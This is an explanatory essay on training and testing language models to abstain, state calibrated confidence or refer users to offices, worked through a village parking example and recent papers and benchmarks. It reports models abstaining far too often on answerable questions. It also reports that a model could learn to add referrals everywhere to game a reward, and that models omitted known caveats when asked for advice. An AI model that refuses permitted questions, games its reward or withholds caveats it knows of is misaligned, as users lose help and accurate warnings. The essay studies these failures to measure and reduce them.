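> No, you can't park on Mill Street past 2 a.m. The village's winter parking page, updated in November, bans parking on village streets from 2 to 6 a.m. until April 15. That should include Mill Street, and I found no exception for the festival. I also found no notice about street closures on Saturday, but I can't rule out that Mill Street will be off limits earlier in the evening. The page lists the Depot Street lot for overnight parking, but I don't know whether it stays open during the festival. Public works, at 555-0142 until 4 p.m. today, can tell you that and whether crews will clear Mill Street or the lot on Saturday night. Any temporary sign that says something different takes precedence.

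The opening "no" answers the visitor's question. The assistant can be firm because it has a good source and a mistaken "no" would only make the visitor walk from the lot. The second sentence gives the exact hours from the page, along with the date so the visitor can judge whether they are still current.

"Should" marks an inference, because the page covers village streets and the assistant hasn't confirmed whether the county controls part of Mill Street. "I found no exception" describes only the search, since the village may have announced an exception elsewhere.

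The sentence about closures is the most important caveat, and it includes the practical consequence. Without "earlier in the evening", the visitor might conclude that the car is safe until 2 a.m. The next sentence includes the lot because the village lists it, but limits the claim to ordinary nights. A shorter answer could drop some of the later sentences, but it should keep the one about the lot, since the visitor still needs somewhere to park.

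The phone number comes from the village's own site, and the visitor can see from the closing time that they should call this afternoon. The suggested question covers both things the assistant couldn't find. The last sentence is for a visitor who arrives after the office has closed.

All of this depends on having the right town. If the visitor named the festival earlier in the conversation, the assistant can state its assumption in the first line, such as "I'm assuming you mean Mill Street in the village where the festival is." The visitor will notice at once if that is wrong, and the assistant doesn't have to delay its answer to ask. The answer must also name the town, because "the village's winter parking page" would look correct to someone thinking of a different village.

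If nothing in the conversation identifies the town, the assistant should ask before giving any hours: "Which town is this Mill Street in? Many snowy towns ban overnight street parking in winter, so I wouldn't count on leaving the car there until I've checked." The second sentence helps a visitor who puts the phone away without replying. Listing the rules for several Mill Streets would be worse, since the visitor might pick the first one. The assistant doesn't need to ask when the answer is the same everywhere, as when someone only wants to know what a snow emergency is.

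## Training a model to hold back when it is guessing

The good answer about Mill Street depends on the assistant noticing that it has a source for the ban's hours but none for a closure. Telling a model to be careful has little effect. In *Honesty over Accuracy*, Mohamadi, Wang and Li (2025) warned 11 leading models that wrong answers would be penalized by up to 100 times the value of a right one. The models typically abstained on less than 1% of questions and got more than 10% wrong. The models that Kalai and colleagues tested responded more to a stated penalty, but still not enough. Researchers have therefore tried to change how models are trained.

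### Labelling what the model doesn't know

Zhang, Diao and colleagues (2023) introduced an early method, *R-Tuning*, that uses the model's own mistakes as labels. They had a model answer every question in a training set once. For each question, they then wrote a training example with the correct answer, followed by "I am sure" if the model had been right and "I am unsure" if it had been wrong. Finally, they fine-tuned the model (continued its training) on these examples. In a variant, an expression of uncertainty replaces the answer.

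The tuned models were generally better at giving right answers more confidence than wrong ones. LLaMA-13B scored 68.9 out of 100 on a measure of this in a broad exam-style test, compared with 51.9 after ordinary fine-tuning. But on unfamiliar subjects in another dataset, LLaMA-7B did slightly worse than it did with ordinary fine-tuning.

For parking rules, the labels could be wrong. Suppose 70% of the villages in the training set ban parking from 2 to 6 a.m. A model that always guesses those hours would get the label "I am sure" for 70% of the villages without having stored a rule for any of them. Zhang, Diao and colleagues also tried asking each question ten times and labelling the half with the most varied answers "unsure", but that would miss these guesses too, because they don't vary.

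The labels also become outdated during training, because they record what the original model could answer. Fine-tuning often helps a model use knowledge it already had, so the model may become able to answer a question while the training example still teaches it to abstain. Zhu, Ma and colleagues (2024), in *Utilize the Flow before Stepping into the Same River Twice*, measured this by fine-tuning Llama 3 8B only on questions it already answered well. Among the questions where the model had originally given the right option a probability below 50%, that probability rose for 69%. A rise doesn't always make the answer correct, so fewer than 69% of the labels for these questions would have been wrong by the end.

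Models trained on such labels can abstain far too often. Zhu and colleagues report that accuracy on the trivia question set TriviaQA fell from 45.05% to 28.57%. To reduce the problem, they first do a practice round of training, then remove from the "I don't know" examples any question on which the model improved. They also drop borderline cases, because two very similar questions could otherwise get opposite labels. This helps, but the labels still come from before the main training begins.

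### Scoring confidence as well as correctness

Reinforcement learning avoids stored labels of this kind. The model writes several answers to a question, software scores them, and training makes the higher-scoring ones more likely. The scores therefore reflect what the current model can do. Usually a right answer scores 1 and anything else scores 0, which rewards guessing.

Damani, Puri and colleagues (2025), in *Beyond Binary Rewards*, had the model state its confidence with each answer and changed the reward to

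reward = c − (q − c)².

Here c is 1 if the answer is right and 0 if it is wrong, and q is the stated confidence. Suppose the model's best guess at the hours of a village's parking ban has a 30% chance of being right. If the model states 30% confidence, it scores 1 − 0.7² = 0.51 when right and −(0.3²) = −0.09 when wrong, for an average of 0.3 × 0.51 − 0.7 × 0.09 = 0.09. If it states 90% confidence, its average score is 0.3 × 0.99 − 0.7 × 0.81 = −0.27.

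If an answer has a chance p of being right and the model states confidence q, the average reward is p² − (q − p)². The model therefore does best by stating its true chance of being right, and among honest answers, likelier ones get a higher reward. If the reward depended only on calibration, a model could write nonsense, state 0% confidence and be perfectly calibrated. When Damani and colleagues rewarded calibration alone across the whole response, accuracy did fall to zero. Under the combined reward, nonsense with 0% confidence gets 0, while an honest guess with a 30% chance of being right gets 0.09 on average.

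The researchers trained Qwen2.5-7B, a small open model, on 20,000 questions, each with eight paragraphs of text. Answering required two particular paragraphs, and the researchers had removed one or both from two thirds of the questions. This resembles a search that misses the village's notice. After this training, the average gap between stated confidence and accuracy on questions of this type was 0.08, compared with 0.54 after ordinary reinforcement learning. Accuracy was about the same, at 44.4% after this training and 46.0% after ordinary reinforcement learning.

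The gains shrank on unfamiliar material. Across six other datasets the gap averaged 0.21, compared with 0.46 after ordinary training. It was still 0.34 on SimpleQA, whose obscure facts most resemble village parking rules of the six. The model got only 12.1% of those questions right, and it gave a right answer higher confidence than a wrong one about 60% of the time, compared with 50% by chance. A separate confidence model had a gap of only 0.06 on SimpleQA but ranked answers no better. A model can be well calibrated on very hard questions by giving nearly all its answers low confidence, but that doesn't help it choose the few worth giving.

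Wu, Liu and colleagues (2025), in *Mitigating LLM Hallucination via Behaviorally Calibrated Reinforcement Learning*, derived the same reward differently. They first put a confidence threshold in each training prompt and penalised wrong answers accordingly, but this failed because the model hardly adjusted to the threshold and abstained too often even when wrong answers carried no penalty. They then had the model state its confidence, which software compared with the threshold afterwards. Averaging the score over all possible thresholds gives 2qc − q², which equals the formula above because c is always 0 or 1.

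An assistant benefits because it can use one stated confidence for questions with different stakes, such as a parking rule and a bakery tip.

Wu and colleagues trained a 4-billion-parameter model on mathematics and then tested it on SimpleQA. Its calibration error was similar to those of Grok 4 and Gemini 2.5 Pro, although it answered far fewer questions correctly. Calibration can therefore carry over somewhat between subjects, which is encouraging for questions about places that no training set covers.

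They also trained the model to mark individual claims as uncertain. On hard mathematics problems, this improved the ratio of right to wrong claims by about 20%, compared with 2% for Gemini 2.5 Pro. The training had no labels for individual steps, so the model learned only from whether the final answer was right. That suits a proof, where one bad step usually ruins the result. In an answer about Mill Street, the parking hours can be right even if the suggested lot is wrong, so a developer would need to check and score each claim separately.

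### Giving abstention its own value

Another option is to score "I don't know" directly. Mohamadi and colleagues do this with a method they call reinforced hesitation. Its training reward follows the grading scheme that Kalai and colleagues propose for tests, in which wrong answers lose points and abstaining scores zero.

They trained several versions of a 4-billion-parameter model on competition mathematics, each with a different penalty. The last three columns below show the average score per question, calculated from their results, if a wrong answer loses 1, 4 or 10 times as many points as a right answer earns.

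| Penalty in training | Right | Wrong | No answer | Score at cost 1 | Score at cost 4 | Score at cost 10 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 88.6% | 11.4% | Almost none | 0.77 | 0.43 | −0.25 |
| 1 | 87.6% | 6.25% | About 6% | 0.81 | 0.63 | 0.25 |
| 10 | About 63% | 2.75% | 34% | 0.60 | 0.52 | 0.35 |

The small penalty removed nearly half of the wrong answers and only one percentage point of right ones. The large penalty removed another 3.5 points of wrong answers but also about 25 points of right ones, so it is worth using only if a wrong answer does more than about seven times as much harm as a right one does good. With the harm of a towed car set at 4, as earlier, the model trained with the small penalty is the better choice. The exact figures would differ for parking questions, where the model would probably be right much less often.

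Too large a penalty can make a model useless. In a separate experiment with logic puzzles, a penalty of 20 led the model to abstain on every puzzle. With a penalty of 10, it abstained on 97% of the easier puzzles early in training, but that rate later fell to about 10%.

Mohamadi and colleagues also used abstention to decide when to pass a question on. The most cautious model tried each question first, and whenever a model abstained, the question went to a less cautious one. This reached 90% accuracy on the mathematics problems with an average of 1.58 model calls. Local questions would make more sense to pass to a search tool, and then to the village office, than to a model more likely to guess.

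Abstaining is more useful when the model explains what is missing. In *Abstain-R1*, Liang, Zhai and Kang (2026) trained a 3-billion-parameter model to do this on questions that lack a necessary detail or contain a false premise. The model earned 0.3 points for saying "I don't know" to such a question and another 0.7 for correctly identifying the problem. It lost a point for abstaining on an answerable question.

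| | Original model | Abstain-R1 | Same training, no penalty for needless abstention |
|---|---|---|---|
| Abstained on unanswerable questions | 9.4% | 68.1% | 82.4% |
| Abstained and correctly identified the problem | 0.6% | 55.1% | 63.8% |
| Abstained on answerable questions | 18.8% | 20.4% | 36.2% |
| Answerable questions right | 48.8% | 57.2% | 46.1% |

The last column shows why a developer has to penalise needless abstention as well as reward useful abstention. The 0.7 bonus contributed less than the table might suggest. Without it, the model still identified the problem 50.2% of the time, mostly because it had already learned to from written examples before reinforcement learning began. A larger model, Qwen2.5 32B, reached 60.1% with no extra training when its prompt contained five worked examples, so developers of large assistants might get much of the benefit from better prompts.

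### Training on facts from a map

A developer can instead try to reduce guessing by teaching the model more about places. *Mitigating Geospatial Knowledge Hallucination in Large Language Models*, from July 2025, tested this with the benchmark GeoHaluBench. Its questions come from OpenStreetMap and a public list of places from the company Foursquare. Each city has 2,100 multiple-choice questions about which places exist, how they relate, and details such as a shop's category or a road's length.

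In one question, the model has to pick the point of interest in Beijing from three options: the invented Silver Spoon Cafe, the real Haidian Library, and "None of the other options". Choosing the café counts as a fabrication and choosing "none" counts as an omission, and the test penalises both equally. Of the 20 models tested, Gemini 2.0 Flash did best on Beijing, with 50.3%, while random choices scored 35.5%. Some models scored below chance, possibly because they chose "none" when they didn't recognise a name.

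The researchers then trained Llama 3.1 8B on several thousand true and false answers taken from the same map data. For example, they marked "noodle restaurant" as a good answer for a branch of Ajisen Ramen and "fast food restaurant" as a bad one. Their method, DynamicKTO, adapts Kahneman-Tversky Optimization (KTO), which learns from single answers marked good or bad. KTO has a setting that controls how far training can move the model from its original behaviour. DynamicKTO varies this setting by question type, using 0.1 for whether a place exists, 0.3 for relations and 0.5 for details.

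| Questions about | Before training | Best standard KTO | DynamicKTO |
|---|---|---|---|
| Which places exist | 40.5% | 43.3% | 57.2% |
| How places relate | 36.2% | 39.1% | 42.6% |
| Details of a place | 28.4% | 30.0% | 46.0% |
| Overall | 35.1% | 37.5% | 48.6% |

The abstract's 29.6% gain is the relative improvement over the best standard KTO, from 37.5% to 48.6%, or about 11 percentage points. But the training also lowered the model's score on MMLU, a test of general knowledge, from 69.2% to 63.8%.

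DynamicKTO's training examples teach the model to prefer a true statement to a false one. They don't teach it to say "I don't know", which the researchers leave for future work. The version of the test used for these scores included the option "Cannot determine", but choosing it earned no points, so a model could raise its score partly by abstaining less.

This approach is of little use for questions about a village. It needs accurate map data for the village, and a developer who has that data can let the assistant look places up instead, as GPT-6 Luna did successfully on *LimoBench*.

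### Leaving the decision to separate software

Training a model to abstain also tends to leave it with a fixed abstention rate. *Strong Yet Controllable LLM Abstention Without Learning to Abstain* (Zhang, Wang and colleagues, October 2026) describes a method, TAPS, that avoids this by keeping the decision outside the model. TAPS first trains the model only to answer correctly. A separate confidence estimator then scores each finished answer, and software withholds any that score below a threshold. The developer can change the threshold without retraining the model.

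A fair comparison has to hold the answer rate fixed. Suppose one model answers 5% of questions and gets 99% of those right, while another answers 80% and gets 90% right. The second might do as well as the first if it answered only the 5% of questions it was most confident about. Zhang, Wang and colleagues therefore set the TAPS threshold to match the answer rate of each model trained to abstain, then compared how often the answers given were wrong.

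The TAPS experiments used three models with 7 to 8 billion parameters and three sets of closed-book factual questions. With a small classifier that reads the model's internal activity as the estimator, TAPS had an average error rate 8.1 percentage points lower than R-Tuning and 9.4 points lower than UCPO, a recent reinforcement learning method. Its error rate was only 1.5 points lower than that of TruthRL, which gives 1 for a right answer, −1 for a wrong one and a chosen value for abstaining. That lead came entirely from Qwen3-8B, and TAPS did slightly worse than TruthRL on the other two models. The main reason to prefer TAPS over TruthRL is therefore its adjustable threshold.

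TruthRL was much harder to adjust. When the researchers raised its abstention reward from −1 to −0.9, the answer rate dropped abruptly, and further increases changed it little.

About 84% of the questions on which TruthRL abstained were ones the original model had got wrong. A strong confidence estimator applied to the original model's answers did equally well, at 85%. TruthRL still had lower error rates, mainly because the training also improved its answers.

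TAPS also has drawbacks. Training for accuracy often weakened the confidence signals in Llama 3.1 8B, so a developer has to refit the estimator whenever the model changes. The classifier needs answers marked right or wrong and access to the model's internals. An alternative estimator that compares ten extra answers needs neither, but takes much more computation. The underlying model also doesn't learn to abstain, because its training penalises an abstention as heavily as a wrong answer, so it would guess freely in a product that used it without the threshold.

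As tested, TAPS also either gives or withholds a whole answer. An assistant would have to split its reply about Mill Street into separate claims to keep the parking hours and leave out a parking lot it had only guessed. Zhang, Wang and colleagues haven't yet tested the method on models that use retrieved text.

### What training for local questions would need

None of these methods rewards a model for naming the office that can supply the missing information. Abstain-R1 comes closest, because it rewards the model for identifying what is missing.

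A developer could reuse the scores from the earlier parking example: 1 for a right answer, −4 for a wrong one and 0.6 for a correct referral. "I don't know" alone would earn 0, and a wrong phone number would lose points. The scoring software would have to check each referral. Otherwise the model could learn to add "contact the village office" to everything, much as Abstain-R1 abstained too often when trained without a penalty. The referral should also earn less than a right answer. Abstain-R1 gives a full point for abstaining and explaining why, which is reasonable when no answer exists but too generous when the ordinance is online.

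Models also need practice with bad search results. *Do Retrieval Augmented Language Models Know When They Don't Know?* (2025) extends R-Tuning to models that are given retrieved text. The extended method trains a model to answer if its stored knowledge and the text contain enough between them, and to abstain otherwise. For Mill Street, that would mean answering when the village's page is present, even if the model has stored nothing about the village.

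Damani and colleagues simulated missing pages, but outdated and misplaced ones are harder to recognise because they appear to contain the answer. A developer could show the model the same question with four different search results:

| Search result | What should earn the reward |
|---|---|
| The village's current parking page | Stating the hours |
| The same page from six years ago | Giving the hours with the date and suggesting a check |
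| A neighbouring town's page | Not using its hours, and searching again or referring |
| No relevant page | Saying that the search found nothing, and referring |

Using all four versions matters because, if the training included only bad results for small towns, the model could learn to abstain whenever it saw an unfamiliar town's name, even when it had the right page.

The correct answers used in training also go out of date. If the village board changes the ban's start time to midnight, a reward based on last year's answer would penalise a model for reading the new page correctly. Reinforcement learning fixes the stale labels in R-Tuning, where the model changes while the fact stays the same, but it does not fix answers that are out of date because the fact has changed.

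One way to keep a training example valid after a local rule changes is to save the search results with the question, along with the date on which the user is supposed to be asking. The model is then rewarded for using those pages properly as of that date. This works even for a one-night closure. It teaches the model to handle evidence, the skill that questions about a village require, rather than to memorize opening hours. Someone still has to check that the saved pages support the answer.

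### Whether small places lose most

A model trained to hold back will probably do so most often for places it has the least information about. If two visitors ask about parking, the one in Chicago might get an answer while the one in a village gets "I don't know". People in small places already get less help from these systems, and the training could widen that gap.

Results for TruthRL suggest that the concern is justified. Qwen2.5-7B trained with TruthRL answered 73% of TriviaQA questions but only 20% of those in PopQA, which has many questions about little-known subjects. It still wasn't cautious enough on PopQA, where 29% of the answers it gave were wrong, compared with 16% on TriviaQA. Neither dataset is about small towns, so this is only indirect evidence.

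GeoHaluBench reports that models do worse in underrepresented places, based on tests in Cairo, Kabul and Sucre, Bolivia, but its scores support this less than it suggests. Across the seven models with published scores for every city, the average was 46% for New York, 42% for Sucre and Beijing, about 40% for Cairo and Kabul, and just under 40% for London. Models clearly did best on New York, but they did about as well on the three underrepresented cities as on Beijing and London. All six places are cities, so the scores don't show how models would do on a village.

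Supporters of restraint reply that a wrong answer is worse for small places than no answer. That depends on the stakes. With the penalties used earlier and a 30% chance of being right about a village, guessing about overnight parking is much worse than not answering, while guessing about a bakery is slightly better.

The objection therefore applies most strongly to a model with one fixed level of caution, which would withhold its guess about the bakery along with its guess about the parking rule. A model that states its confidence, or a system like TAPS with an adjustable threshold, can treat the two guesses differently.

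Training can also leave a model overconfident about villages if few of the training questions are about them. Suppose 90% of the questions are about cities, where the model is right 80% of the time, and 10% are about villages, where it is right 20% of the time. If it states 74% confidence on every question, it is perfectly calibrated on average but far too confident about villages. Under Damani and colleagues' reward, learning to tell the two apart would raise its average score by only about 0.03. If half the questions were about villages, the gain would be 0.09, almost three times as large.

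Adding village questions could therefore make a model more honest about small places without teaching it more about them. For the model to also answer more questions about those places, a developer has to improve the search and the sources it uses.

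## Testing whether a model defers at the right times

Accuracy alone can't show whether a model trained to defer does so on the right questions. Suppose two models each get the same 100 invented questions about small towns. Model A answers all 100 and gets 45 right. Model B answers 60 and gets 40 of them right. It refers the other 40 questions to an office, and names the right office for 30 of those.

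| Measure | Model A | Model B |
|---|---|---|
| Right answers out of 100 questions | 45 | 40 |
| Answer rate | 100% | 60% |
| Selective accuracy | 45% | 67% |
| Score with one point off per wrong answer | −10 | +20 |
| Referrals that named the right office | No referrals | 75% |

Model A scores higher on accuracy, but it gave 55 wrong answers and Model B gave 20. If each correct answer earns one point and each wrong answer loses c points, A scores 45 − 55c and B scores 40 − 20c. A is better only if c is less than 1/7, meaning a wrong answer does less than one-seventh as much harm as a correct answer does good. Few parking mistakes are that minor.

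The other measures can mislead too. A model could reach 100% selective accuracy by answering one easy question, and a model that never answered would score 0, higher than A. With the earlier parking values of −4 for a wrong answer and 0.6 for a correct referral, B scores 40 − 80 + 18 = −22. A model that referred all 100 questions and named the right office 75 times would score 45. B should therefore answer fewer questions about parking, though not necessarily about bakeries.

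The table also doesn't show how many of B's referrals were unnecessary. If both models would have given the same answers, B referred five questions that it would have got right and 35 that it would have got wrong. To find the actual number, a tester has to make B answer the questions it referred.

### What current benchmarks measure

*AA-Omniscience* (Jackson, Keating and colleagues, 2025) uses the same score as the table, with one point subtracted for each wrong answer. Artificial Analysis, the benchmarking firm that runs it, says the current version has 3,000 questions on 42 topics in fields such as business, law, health and software. Models answer without search, and a grading model marks each response as correct, incorrect, partial or not attempted.

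The benchmark also reports a hallucination rate, which is the share of wrong answers among all responses that weren't correct, including abstentions. Model A's rate would be 55/55, or 100%, and Model B's would be 20/60, or 33%. A model that got 99 questions right and one wrong would also have a rate of 100%, so the rate makes sense only alongside accuracy.

In early November 2026, Artificial Analysis' *AA-Omniscience v1.1* page listed Gemini 4 Carbon first with a net score of 54, followed by Claude Opus 5.5 with 48 and Claude Fable 5.1 with 46. Fable 5.1 was the most accurate, with 68% right, and its net score implies that it got about 22% wrong. Gemini 4 Carbon's net score and 11% hallucination rate imply about 59% right and 5% wrong. With a penalty of 4 per wrong answer, Gemini 4 Carbon would score about 40 and Fable 5.1 about −20.

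Gemini 4 Argon had the lowest hallucination rate, 4%, but it wasn't in the top three on net score, so it can't have got more than about 48% of the questions right. Newer OpenAI models guess much more often. Artificial Analysis' *OpenAI has the #2 model in the Intelligence Index* (November 17, 2026) gives hallucination rates of 59% for GPT-6.2 Astra and 55% for GPT-6.2 Sol, although only Claude Fable 5.2 was more accurate than Astra.

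The best scores have still risen a lot in a year. At the launch in November 2025, the leading models scored slightly above zero, according to Artificial Analysis (2025). The firm has since replaced many of the questions, so the scores aren't directly comparable. But when Artificial Analysis (2026) compared the two versions, models averaged two points lower on the new one, so easier questions can't explain the rise.

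AbstentionBench (Kirichenko et al., 2025) uses 20 datasets to test whether models decline questions they shouldn't answer, such as ones that leave out a necessary detail. A visitor who asks a local question without naming the town leaves out such a detail. *The Missing "I Don't Know"* (Ravikumar, 2026) reports that further training for reasoning made abstention 24% worse on average, though this is based on only two pairs of models.

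HalluLens, also from 2025, includes questions about things that don't exist and checks whether models describe them as real. GeoHaluBench's invented café in Beijing works similarly. Such questions are easy to grade, because any specific detail in the answer must be made up. But a model that rejects unfamiliar names can still invent a parking rule for a village it recognises. The original results for AbstentionBench and HalluLens also predate the current leading models, so they don't show how those models perform.

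### Whether caution depends on the wording

A high abstention rate doesn't prove that a model weighs the risk of being wrong. In *Abstention Is Not Threshold Compliance*, Moon (2026) tested this in November with 12 versions of four open models, each with 3 to 8 billion parameters. The prompt stated a version of Kalai and colleagues' scoring rule that gave 1 point for a right answer, 0 for a wrong one and t for an abstention. This again made t the confidence a model needed before answering. In some prompts, Moon added the line "Reply with only your answer, or with 'I abstain'." The table shows the average share of 500 trivia questions on which the models abstained.

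| Prompt | No scoring rule | t = 0.5 | t = 0.75 | t = 0.9 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Without the extra line | 4% | 24% | 20% | 19% |
| With the extra line | 54% | 93% | 91% | 92% |

The extra line had a huge effect and the threshold had almost none. Without the line, the models even abstained slightly less often when abstaining was worth more. One model made inconsistent decisions across thresholds in up to 40% of cases, such as declining a question at a low threshold but answering it at a higher one.

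Moon then told the models how likely their answer was to be right, so they should only have had to compare that probability with the threshold. The small models still barely responded to the threshold. Two 14-billion-parameter models, Qwen3-14B and Phi-4, did use it in this test, but their abstention rates on ordinary questions rose by only about three percentage points when the threshold went from 0.5 to 0.9.

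Moon also trained one model to follow stated thresholds. At a threshold of 0.75, it answered 1% of questions, but adding "Keep your reply to a few words" raised this to at least 93%. People often ask assistants for short answers, so developers should test whether a model still defers at the right times when asked to be brief.

Applying the threshold with separate software worked better, but only on familiar material. When Moon set the software's cut-off using TriviaQA and applied it to the more obscure questions in PopQA, the software did worse at a threshold of 0.75 than if it had abstained on every question. This supports the earlier warning against setting a cut-off on questions about cities and using it for villages.

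These results may not apply to the largest models, since the ones that Kalai and colleagues tested did respond to the penalty.

A model's caution can also depend on the purpose of the question. In *When Helpfulness Overrides Causal Caution* (June 2026), Okumura gave GPT 5.5, Gemini 3.1 Pro and two Claude models (Opus 4.7 and Sonnet 4.6) six business statistics that didn't establish cause and effect. In one, the time staff took to write reports fell by 40% after a company adopted AI, but the company had changed its workflow at the same time. Okumura presented each statistic to each model twenty times, asking for academic analysis in ten and management advice in the other ten. A reply counted as cautious if it gave a specific reason for doubt, such as the change in workflow.

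When the request was academic, 92–100% of each model's replies were cautious, compared with 7–18% when the user asked for advice. Nearly all the cautious advice came from one scenario, in which the user asked, "How should we judge this?" In the other five, the user wanted a recommendation or help presenting one, and one reply in 200 was cautious. After a follow-up request to reconsider "from the perspective of causal relationships", 73–100% of replies were cautious. The models could evidently identify the problem but usually didn't mention it when asked for advice.

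Okumura suggests that a tendency to be helpful suppresses caution. But the academic request also included an instruction to examine the data from the perspective of causal relationships, which comes close to asking for the caution that Okumura measured. The gap may therefore come partly from the difference in instructions. Claude Opus 4.7 graded all the replies, including its own, and Okumura checked only 50 of them by hand.

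Under either explanation, a test of local questions should phrase them as a visitor would. A visitor who asks "Can I leave my car on Mill Street tonight?" wants advice. Testing a model with "Assess the evidence about overnight parking on Mill Street" instead would probably make it look more careful than it is in actual use.

### The case for scoring abstention

In September, Ravikumar argued that three findings about unreliable models all point to the models' failure to abstain. One study found that training models to reason made them more likely to call tools they didn't have, even when the training covered only mathematics. In another, software flagged sensitive passages in models' answers for the models to rewrite. GPT-5 reworded the passages and kept the answers useful, while smaller models cut their answers by 50–73%. The third finding is a proof that if a system always answers, and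 gives the same answer however someone words the question, it must be wrong infinitely often on some kinds of problem.

The three are rather loosely connected. A model that shortens a sensitive passage is following a policy and may be fully able to cover the subject accurately. Ravikumar also accepts that the proof doesn't apply directly to today's language models, since they don't reason as consistently as it assumes.

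Penalizing wrong answers more than abstentions can change how models rank. Ravikumar rescored eight models from 2024 on SimpleQA, subtracting one point for each wrong answer. GPT-4o fell from second place on accuracy to sixth, behind Claude 3 Haiku, which got only 5% of the questions right but didn't attempt 75% of them. All eight models scored below zero. Ravikumar recommends publishing scores for a range of penalties so that developers can choose the penalty that fits their product.

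Like Kalai and colleagues, Ravikumar blames leaderboards for giving no credit for abstaining, but Ravikumar's examples are four older benchmarks, including MMLU and the mathematics test GSM8K. At least one current ranking gives some credit. In Artificial Analysis' overall index, avoiding hallucinations on AA-Omniscience counts for 5% and accuracy on it for 10%. Ravikumar also discusses the objection that developers have already improved abstention through training, without better benchmarks. The recent AA-Omniscience scores don't show whether this is true, because developers may have trained their models with that benchmark in mind.

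For local questions, it is more useful to distinguish questions that nobody could answer with the tools available from questions that a particular model can't answer because it lacks the knowledge. Ravikumar's example of the first kind is asking a model with no clock or search tool for the current time in Park Forest Village. A tester can mark any specific answer to that question as a guess. If the question is about a village's parking hours, the tester also has to find out whether the model knew them, which Ravikumar regards as an unsolved problem.

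OpenAI's Model Spec Evals (Guo and Wolfe, March 2026) have 596 prompts on 225 parts of the Model Spec, and only a small share of them cover uncertainty. GPT-5 Thinking grades each reply five times on a scale of 1 to 7, and the reply passes if the median grade is 6 or 7. GPT-4o passed 72% of the time, GPT-5 Thinking 89% and the later GPT-5.4 Thinking 87%.

Guo and Wolfe report that newer models did better at honesty and transparency. But the test averaged fewer than three prompts for each part of the Spec, so the results can't show much about a single instruction, such as the one to express uncertainty. Guo and Wolfe call the test a low-resolution view and warn against taking the absolute scores too seriously.

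### A test for local questions

None of these benchmarks tests whether an assistant sends a visitor to the right village office, and LocalBench doesn't even give credit for declining to answer. A developer or university could build a test that scores both.

The tester first has to choose which places to include. A reasonable method is to pick 50 places at random from each of four groups: those with under 1,000 people, 1,000 to 10,000, 10,000 to 100,000, and more than 100,000. This is a compromise between picking places in proportion to population, which would make most of the questions about cities, and giving every place an equal chance, which would include many tiny villages that few people ask about. The tester can report each group separately and weight them by population for an overall figure.

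Each place gets one question about a rule, one about a current condition and one about know-how, for 600 questions in all. The tester should report the three kinds separately, because in a combined score, good answers on parking ordinances could hide invented answers about closures. With 50 questions of each kind per group, a score near 50% has a margin of error of about 14 percentage points, so the test can detect a large gap between villages and cities but not a small one.

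The tester can get most of the correct answers with two calls per place. The clerk can confirm the rule and say which office handles closures, and that office can describe conditions that day. The tester records who gave each answer and when, and asks the models the questions about conditions within a few hours of the call. Residents answer the know-how questions without hearing one another's answers.

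Each real place has an invented counterpart in the same state, with a plausible name that doesn't appear in the national register of place names. The models get the same three questions about both places. A model that gives both the same parking hours is probably guessing.

The test needs matched questions that a model should answer itself, such as which county the village is in or whether a driver there may park in front of a fire hydrant. A model that sends a visitor to the clerk for these defers too readily.

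For the harder questions, the tester can tell a model to answer the ones it declined. Moon used a similar instruction to find out what models would have said. If the forced answer is right for the real village and different for the invented twin, the model may well have known the rule, and the deferral was probably needless. If the model gives the same answer for both, deferring was probably right. This doesn't fully solve the problem Ravikumar describes, since a lucky guess can still look like knowledge, but it should make such mistakes less common.

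The models answer all of these questions once with search off and once with it on. A third run uses the rule questions for real places, and the software returns a saved copy of the village's page with an old date. The tester changes the hours in half of the copies and leaves the rest correct, so a model can't do well by rejecting every old page. As in training, a good answer gives the hours with the page's date and suggests checking them.

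Graders can reuse the Institute for Strategic Dialogue's categories (accurate, incomplete, outdated and inaccurate) and add one for deferral. They should grade each claim separately and define deferral clearly. For one of Moon's models, one grading method counted 20% of replies as abstentions, while another counted 1% of the same replies. A reply that gives hours and adds "check with the village" should count as an answer with a referral, so it still loses points if the hours are wrong.

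The tester checks each referral by opening the link and confirming that the page covers the right place and subject. Phone numbers need more care, because a wrong one may belong to a private person. The tester should first compare each number with those the village supplied, then call each matching number once during office hours. Any other number counts as wrong unless the village confirms it.

The results should show whether models are too cautious about small places. Ravikumar recommends using questions of similar difficulty for different groups and reporting each group's abstention rate together with the model's accuracy on the questions it answered. If a model answers a smaller share of questions about villages than about cities, but its answers about villages are more often correct, its standard for answering is probably too strict for villages.

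### Cost and the missing ground truth

The estimates below are for testing five models, with staff time at $40 an hour. They leave out the time needed to design the test.

| Work | Assumption | Cost |
|---|---|---|
| Confirming rules and conditions | One hour for each of 200 places | $8,000 |
| Interviewing residents | Five people per place, each with half an hour of staff time and a $20 payment | $40,000 |
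| Checking referrals | 3,000 different links and numbers, five minutes each | $10,000 |
| Grading a sample by hand | 3,000 answers, three minutes each | $6,000 |
| Running the models | 18,000 answers at 10 cents each | $1,800 |

The total is about $66,000, which a large AI developer could easily afford. Leaving out the know-how questions would save at least $40,000, but the test would no longer cover where residents park. To repeat the test later, the tester would have to check every current condition again and ask each clerk whether the rule had changed.

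Know-how is also the part with no agreed correct answer. A clerk can settle what the ordinance says, and someone standing on Mill Street can see whether it is closed, but no one has the authority to decide which parking lot is best. The tester could accept any lot named by at least two of the five residents, as long as no rule forbids it. That would still reject a good tip that only one resident knows about. If all five name different lots, the tester should leave the question out of the accuracy score and check only whether the model presents its suggestion as a tip and gives its source.
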